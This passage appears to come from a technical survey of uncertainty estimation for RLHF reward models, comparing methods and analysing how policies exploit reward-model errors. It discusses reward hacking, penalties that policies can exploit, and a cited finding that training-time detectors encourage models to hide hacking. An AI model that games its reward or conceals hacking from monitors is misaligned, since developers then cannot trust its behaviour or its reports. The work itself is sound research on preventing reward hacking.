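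Their training method, AdvPO, uses the worst head weights in the confidence region, chosen once for the whole policy. This lowers the policy's average reward by b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the average difference in features between the policy's responses and a set of reference responses. The penalty is milder than it would be if each response were penalized separately, because opposite differences cancel in the average. If half of a policy's responses are five units more formal than the references and half are five units less formal, an error in the formality weight doesn't change the average reward, and AdvPO subtracts nothing.

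For the final comparison, the researchers trained reward models on human choices. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The test used 200 dialogue prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. The table leaves out ties.

| | Dialogue, wins | Dialogue, losses | TL;DR, wins | TL;DR, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5% | 27.0% | 50% | 30% |
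| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74% | 17% |

Reference responses account for much of AdvPO's success on TL;DR. The fairest test of the uncertainty estimate is the comparison with PPO that also used reference responses. AdvPO won on both datasets, but with so few prompts either result could be due to chance. The result for the penalty on each response in dialogue could also be due to chance.

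The matrix M is also questionable, because it sums over single responses instead of differences between responses. The proof behind U uses a step from models in which each observation depends on one feature vector. Bradley-Terry choices depend only on differences, so the comparisons may contain no information about a feature that appears in every response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which the differences lie along one feature but the responses also contain another. The paper's confidence region uses the matrix of differences.

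The choice of matrix can reverse which response has the more uncertain reward difference. Suppose that in the two-weight model's 9,900 comparisons of completeness, one response has features (1, 3) and the other (0, 3). The 100 comparisons of formality are between (0, 1) and (0, 0). The comparisons of completeness contain no information about the value of formality, but each is included in M as if it did. With b = 1, the standard deviation of the reward difference is 0.07 for the ordinary response and 0.01 for the unusual one.

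M therefore measures how familiar a response's features are, not how firmly the comparisons determine its reward. Familiarity can still help when a policy produces strange text, which may explain the good results. The confidence region is also less rigorous than it sounds, because b is in practice a penalty strength that one has to tune. The researchers chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, but a region containing 95% of a Gaussian over 4,096 weights with covariance M⁻¹ would need a b² of about 4,200.

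### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* is the most systematic comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models so far. It covers these methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on a frozen network | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on one frozen network | 32 billion |
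| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off parts of the last internal vector | 4 billion |

The dropout method fine-tunes a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and calculates a response's reward from how much fine-tuning changed its probability. The smallest base models had 0.6 billion parameters. The study used three training datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

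Each method gives every reward an interval. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If w is the accuracy, CT the share of all predictions that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

CT/(w + 0.2(1−w)) − CF/((1−w) + 0.2w).

The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which both keep the network frozen, did much better when that network came from Skywork, a family of reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. When they started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features. Improvements diminished as models got larger, which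 the study attributes to overconfidence.

The starting model's effect may be partly due to accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates. A model with zero-width intervals, and so no uncertainty estimate, would score 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%.

The calibration results are also hard to interpret. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.1 for every method. The study also measured how far the actual choice frequencies fell outside the predicted intervals, and this error was usually below 0.04. A low interval error doesn't show that the widths are right, because infinitely wide intervals would have an error of zero and zero-width intervals would have half the ordinary calibration error.

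The Bayesian head's intervals also differ from those of a true Laplace approximation. The study leaves the factor p(1−p) out of H so that H can be updated with little computation when new comparisons arrive. Since this factor never exceeds 0.25, the standard deviations are at most half the Laplace values wherever the data outweigh the prior.

The study also calculates each response's interval separately. In the two-weight model, the rewards of two equally formal responses with features (4, 5) and (3, 5) each have a standard deviation of about 1.1, but the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the order of the two responses is practically certain.

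*RewardUQ* trained no policy and took all its test responses from a fixed benchmark. Its results therefore help with choosing a starting model, but they can't show whether any of these methods detects the responses that optimising a policy would find.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used a Bayesian head's uncertainty for a different purpose, to choose which responses people should compare next. They calculated the exact Hessian for a head with about 512 weights and report better results from the same number of comparisons. This suggests that the uncertainty estimate is useful, but choosing informative comparisons is easier than remaining reliable when policy training exploits the reward model's errors.

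### Dependence on the prior and the features

In directions that no comparison covers, the variance comes entirely from the prior. Suppose we add a third feature, the number of emojis, to the two-weight model, and the two responses in every comparison contain equally many. The emoji weight then keeps its prior variance of 1/λ. If a response has two more emojis than its reference, the emojis alone give the reward difference a standard deviation of 2 when λ = 1 and 0.2 when λ = 100. Constant SGD would give this weight no spread, so a Laplace approximation is more cautious here.

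Yang and colleagues set λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. In the two-weight model this gives a λ of about 1, because both measured weights are close to 1. The method thus assumes that unmeasured weights are about as large as measured ones, which is reasonable but can't be tested with the same comparisons. This assumption matters a great deal for LoRA, because with 4.2 million weights and 100,000 comparisons, the prior alone determines the variance in at least 97% of directions. Changing λ rescales this part of the variance by the same factor for all responses, so the variance still shows which responses are unfamiliar, but not how much to penalise them.

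It is also easy to use two different priors by mistake. *RewardUQ*'s formulas add the same λ to the average loss when training the head, but to the summed curvature when calculating H. With 62,000 comparisons, the training prior's precision (1/variance) is therefore 62,000 times that of the prior used to calculate uncertainty. In an unmeasured direction, the reported standard deviation is about 250 times what the training prior implies.

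A Laplace approximation also describes only one minimum. That is enough for a head on a frozen network, whose loss has a single minimum, but LoRA training could end in different regions that a single Gaussian can't cover. Combining the method with an ensemble, as Yang and colleagues did, partly addresses this.

Missing features are a more serious problem. A Bayesian head, like an ensemble of heads on one network, gives a true answer and a false one the same reward and the same variance if the network's last internal vector is the same for both. More comparisons would shrink that variance without making the answers distinguishable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model, one that can't represent the truth with any weights. Laplace-LoRA can include uncertainty about how the network computes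 its features, but only for changes that its small matrices can make. Separately pretrained reward models may have learned different features, so they can disagree about an answer whose reward looks certain under every Laplace approximation around a single network.

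## What happens when the policy optimises against the estimate

Researchers usually test an uncertainty estimate on responses that were not selected for high reward. A policy moves towards high rewards, and some rewards are high only because the reward model overestimates them. An estimate can therefore be accurate on average but wrong about the responses the policy produces after optimisation. In the two-weight model, the posterior covariance predicts the size of the overestimate, but the covariance of constant-learning-rate SGD gives a prediction about 25 times too small.

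### Why selection favours overestimates

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a change to a system makes it worse by an amount e, and a test measures the effect with Gaussian error of standard deviation e. The test is right on average, but if developers adopt the change only when the test shows an improvement, the tests that lead to adoption overstate the effect by about 1.53e on average.

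Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that it also invalidates standard measures of uncertainty for the selected candidate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines policies that were chosen and then evaluated with predictive models, and finds that spurious gains can remain even if the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated, and even if the evaluation uses a model trained on separate data.

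Calibration fails as a check in the two-weight model because the held-out comparisons are mostly about completeness. The fitted completeness weight is typically wrong by 0.022, which changes the predicted probability of a choice by 0.4 percentage points. The formality weight is typically wrong by 0.224, which changes the probability by 4.5 points, but only 1% of comparisons involve formality. The average error on held-out comparisons is therefore about half a point, so the reward model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

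### The size of the overestimate

To calculate how these errors affect the policy, let f be a response's two features, measured from their average under the original policy. Suppose the features are independent standard normals under that policy. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights and β the weight of the KL penalty. The original density is proportional to e^(−‖f‖²/2), and the best policy's density is proportional to that times e^(θ̂ᵀf/β). Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same spread as the original, centred on θ̂/β.

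The reward model therefore predicts an average reward of θ̂ᵀθ̂/β. If the true weights are θ, the actual average is θᵀθ̂/β, so the overestimate is (θ̂ − θ)ᵀθ̂/β. Suppose θ̂ is correct on average over many possible datasets and has the posterior covariance V. The expected overestimate is then

Tr(V)/β = (0.0005 + 0.05)/β = 0.0505/β.

The errors don't cancel, because they also affect how far the policy moves. The policy moves further towards formal responses when the formality weight is too high than when it is too low, so overestimates count for more than underestimates. Formality accounts for 99% of the total. Using the covariance of constant-learning-rate SGD instead of V gives 0.0020/β, which is about 25 times too small.

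With only two weights, the overestimate is small compared with the real gain of 2/β, but it grows with the number of poorly measured directions. Suppose the model has 100 further features that people don't care about, each measured by 100 comparisons. Each of their weights has a variance of 0.04, so the reward model predicts a gain of about 6/β, of which only 2/β is real.

Best-of-n selection has the same problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proves that, for a linear reward with Gaussian features, best-of-n achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ) of the best possible reward. Here ρ is the reward variance from irrelevant features divided by the variance from relevant ones. In the example with 100 irrelevant features, ρ is about 2, so the fraction is about 58%.

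Afrin and Shihab prove a more general upper limit. If the errors of n candidates have Gaussian-like tails and variance v, the selected response's reward is too high by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any error shared by all responses to the prompt. This limit can be far above the actual average overestimate. In the original two-weight model with n = 12,500, the limit is about 0.98 but the average overestimate is about 0.07, because most of the variation in reward there is real.

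The calculation of 0.0505/β depends on three further assumptions:

- **The reward model has the right form.** The calculation includes only errors that come from limited data, not systematic ones such as overrating very formal responses.
- **The prior is too broad to matter.** If the true weights really came from the prior, and θ̂ were the posterior mean, the expected overestimate would be zero. The prior would already have pulled each uncertain weight towards zero by the right amount.
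- **The policy can vary formality much more than the comparisons did.** If formality had a standard deviation of only 0.1 under the original policy, the KL penalty would hold it back, and the expected overestimate would be 0.001/β. Constant SGD at its tuned learning rate would predict this total correctly, although it would attribute 99% of it to completeness instead of half.

### Three ways to penalise uncertainty

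Developers commonly lower an uncertain reward by replacing it with the mean minus k standard deviations, the mean minus λ times the variance, or the lowest score from any ensemble member.

The first rule comes from the worst case when the true weights could lie anywhere within k standard deviations of θ̂, an ellipsoid in weight space. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives to a response with gradient g is gᵀθ̂ − k√(gᵀVg), which is the mean reward minus k standard deviations.

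Hahami and colleagues derive the other two by imagining an opponent who chooses the distribution of the reward. The opponent wants a low reward but pays a cost for moving away from the estimated distribution p. If Q is the opponent's choice, the resulting reward is the minimum over Q of

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p).

The minimum is at Q proportional to p·e^(−r/β), which gives low rewards extra weight. Substituting this back gives −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where the average is over p. Expanding the logarithm gives

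mean − variance/(2β) + (third cumulant)/(6β²) − …

If p is Gaussian, the series ends at the variance term, so λ should be 1/(2β). The formula approaches the mean as β grows, and the lowest reward possible under p as β shrinks to zero.

The variance rule can be much too severe when the distribution isn't Gaussian. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a reward of 3 and the other two give it −1. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −2.9, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.6. Estimating the variance from a few samples adds more error.

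Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself require a penalty for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also show that a standard probabilistic interpretation of KL-penalised training gives β log E[e^(r/β)], which raises uncertain rewards. A developer who trusts the posterior and wants the highest expected reward would use the mean. A penalty makes sense for someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes or doesn't fully trust the prior.

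*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* illustrates the value of caution with three options, the worst of which has the most uncertain reward. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random. Accounting for the uncertainty reduced this chance to 0.15%. But the example assumes the variances are known, and constant-learning-rate SGD gets them wrong.

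### A penalty with the wrong shape

The two-weight model shows what a wrong covariance does to a policy. If a feature's fitted weight is θ̂ᵢ and its estimated variance is sᵢ, the variance rule moves the policy's average for that feature to

θ̂ᵢ/(β + 2λsᵢ).

Suppose again that people like formality only up to 2 units, and each further unit lowers the true reward by 1. The table uses β = 0.1, for which Hahami and colleagues' formula gives λ = 5. The table also shows a penalty 50 times stronger, because constant SGD's variances are so small.

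| Source of the variance | λ | Average completeness | Average formality | True reward of the average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Posterior | 5 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| SGLD, ε = 1 | 5 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Constant SGD | 5 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Constant SGD | 250 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Constant SGD, minibatches of 2,048 | 250 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Constant SGD, reshuffled data | 250 | 2.4 | 9.4 | −3.0 |

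The posterior penalty keeps nearly all of the improvement in completeness and limits formality to 1.7 units. The constant-SGD penalty depends only on a response's distance from the average, so it moves the policy's average exactly as a larger KL coefficient would. Raising λ to 250 has the same effect on the average as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.6. The true reward can't exceed 4 under any penalty that depends only on this distance, because completeness and formality always move together.

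Large minibatches make the result worse. The finite learning rate inflates the estimated variance of completeness, so the penalty falls most heavily on ordinary improvements. Reshuffling causes the opposite error for formality, whose estimated variance falls almost to zero. The penalty then removes most of the improvement in completeness but hardly any of the excess formality, and the policy ends up worse than before training.

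The posterior penalty also works here partly by luck, because the comparisons provide little information about the feature that the model overrates. With a million comparisons in the same proportions, formality would reach 9.5 under the penalty, and the true reward would be only 4.5.

Some other penalties can share constant SGD's weakness. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the inverse covariance of ordinary responses' features to penalise unusual ones. The paper interprets this as caution about uncertain directions. But in the two-weight model, ordinary responses vary equally in completeness and formality, so the penalty would be the same in both directions. It measures how unusual a response is for the original policy, which may differ from how well the comparisons determine its reward.

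### How penalties behave as selection gets stronger

Yu and colleagues tested a penalty for unfamiliar responses in best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A large reproduction error marked a response as unfamiliar and lowered its reward. They then selected from up to 512 responses generated by a 3-billion-parameter language model and checked whether the selected answers were correct.

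| Selection by | GSM8K, best accuracy at any n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best accuracy at any n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, choosing the most familiar response worked better than any method that used the reward. This suggests the penalty partly measures quality directly, for example by favouring responses that follow the required answer format. It may help less in open-ended writing, where an unfamiliar response can be good.

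The penalty's design strongly affected the results. In a separate GSM8K test, the reward model alone reached 71.2% at n = 512. A penalty based on the reward model's features raised this to 81.0%, while an equally weighted penalty based on a random network's features raised it only to 74.9%. Networks that reproduced the features more accurately gave slightly worse results. Yu and colleagues explain that such a network can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer identifies those responses.

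In reinforcement learning, the strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. Sun and colleagues tried three values with their own reward model, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation. With λ = 0 the policy deteriorated about as it did with an ordinary reward model, and with λ = 50 it failed to learn a stable strategy. They got their best result with λ = 10. A developer can choose λ this way only with a trustworthy measure of the policy's quality.

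In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the last-layer uncertainty estimate rose during ordinary PPO training but stayed stable when the training method penalised it. The gold score also stayed high with the penalty, which suggests that the policy kept to responses the reward model scores reliably. Without that evidence, the stable estimate could also mean that the policy had found errors the estimate misses. On TL;DR summaries, disagreement among smaller reward models tracked the growing error poorly, even with five models instead of three.

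A smaller overestimate doesn't always mean a better choice. When Afrin and Shihab selected the highest-scoring of 32 responses, going from one evaluator to four reduced the overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80, but the quality lost relative to the best available response fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. They tested only one group of four evaluators, so the exact figures may not generalise.

### An alarm instead of a penalty

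Developers could instead keep the uncertainty estimate out of the reward and use it as an alarm that goes off above a threshold. The alarm needs only a sensible threshold and an estimate that ranks responses correctly. If developers set the threshold using the original policy's responses, errors in the estimate's overall scale don't matter, because multiplying every variance by the same constant scales the threshold to match.

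Suppose the alarm threshold is set so that 1% of the original policy's responses exceed it. The table shows how often the alarm would flag responses from two trained policies. One has raised average completeness by 4 units, a real improvement, and the other has raised average formality by 4 units by exploiting the reward model.

| Source of the variance | Flagged, more complete | Flagged, more formal |
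|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1% | 92% |
| SGLD, ε = 1 | 3% | 92% |
| Constant SGD | 87% | 87% |
| Constant SGD, minibatches of 2,048 | 91% | 74% |

Coarse-step SGLD gives almost as good a warning as the exact posterior, even though its standard deviation for completeness is more than three times the exact value. It works as long as minibatch noise adds much less variance than the poorly measured directions already have, so larger datasets need a lower learning rate.

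Constant SGD flags the policy that exploits the reward model as often as the one that really improves. Its flags depend on how far a policy has moved, which the KL divergence already measures without any saved weights. With large minibatches, constant SGD flags the improved policy more often than the exploiting one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* argues against using uncertainty only as "a passive diagnostic signal". In its experiments, a policy trained with an uncertainty discount kept safety violations near zero as annotation noise rose from 10% to 30%, while the other methods steadily got worse. Uncertainty used only as a diagnostic also can't improve a policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a similar point about statistical corrections for the winner's curse, which give a less biased estimate of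 a policy's value but don't change the policy.

The main argument for an alarm is that a policy has no direct incentive to evade it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) write that reward hacking in coding tasks is often detectable but hard to prevent, partly because interventions during training encourage models to hide it. They therefore use a few smaller training runs to predict when hacking will become dominant under a new training plan. In one application, this helped them find a task order that allowed 96.6% longer training without hacking. Coding rewards usually come from tests instead of a learned reward model, but a policy has the same incentive to hide hacking whenever a detector's output becomes part of the reward.

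Acting on an alarm still applies some selection pressure. A developer who saves ten versions of a policy and keeps the one with the fewest flagged responses is doing best-of-10 selection, which amounts to at most 1.4 nats. Training can move a policy by tens of nats, so an alarm is under much less selection pressure than a penalty applied during training.

### The penalised reward as a new target

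A reward with an uncertainty penalty is still an imperfect measure of quality, and a policy can exploit it. Afrin and Shihab's limit on the overestimate applies to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain as well behaved given everything the search has seen. They note that this condition can fail when the policy itself is being trained.

Sun and colleagues' penalty has a weakness of this kind. They define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other recent responses. If two distributions each have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when their means differ by 4. With λ = 10, a response whose reward is 4 above all the others would get a penalty of 1.4 instead of nearly 10. An extreme reward could therefore make a response look certain. This method still had the highest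 win rate in their experiments.

A limit on the KL divergence restricts how far this exploitation can go. In the two-weight model, if the policy's average moves but its spread stays the same, its overestimate cannot exceed ‖θ̂ − θ‖·√(2K) at a KL divergence of K, whatever the penalty. ‖θ̂ − θ‖ is typically about 0.22, so the limit is about 0.9 at 8 nats. This limit covers only errors in the two weights, and a dislike of very formal responses would add to the overestimate. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Coste and colleagues, a KL penalty strong enough to eliminate over-optimisation on its own lowered the gold score considerably, but a small one was enough when combined with an uncertainty penalty.

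*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on a fixed dataset and then on new responses. More conservative training in the first stage, which kept the policy closer to the original, led to more reward hacking in the second, when the policy reached unfamiliar responses.

Using only twenty saved sets of weights also weakens the penalty, because their differences span at most 19 directions and the estimated variance is zero in every direction outside that span. In the example with 100 irrelevant features, about 80% of the policy's useless movement (measured by squared distance) therefore goes unpenalised, however large λ is and even if the samples come from the exact posterior. Drawing new weights for every batch of responses would penalise all the directions over time. This is easy with a Laplace approximation or SWAG, which store a distribution, but SGLD would have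 to keep running during policy training. New samples wouldn't fix constant SGD, because they would still come from a distribution with the wrong shape.

New human labels can correct the reward model itself. In the two-weight model, 100 new comparisons in the original proportions would include only one about formality and reduce the expected overestimate by about 1%. If all 100 were about formality, they would halve the overestimate. Even labelling the responses that constant SGD flags would reduce it by a third, if half of them were unusually formal and half unusually complete. Labels on very formal responses could also reveal that people dislike such responses, which no analysis of the existing comparisons can do.

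A fair test of using uncertainty to choose which responses to label should compare it with labelling random responses from the current policy, since these would also include many that exploit the reward model. Gleave and Irving found no advantage in choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports better results with a newer method: reward models trained on actively chosen comparisons selected better responses than those trained on the same number of random ones. This held for three labelling budgets and two judges, both of them reward models. But the reward models selected from only eight responses at a time, which limits the KL divergence from the original policy to 1.2 nats, and the comparisons came from a fixed pool instead of a policy that was exploiting the reward model.
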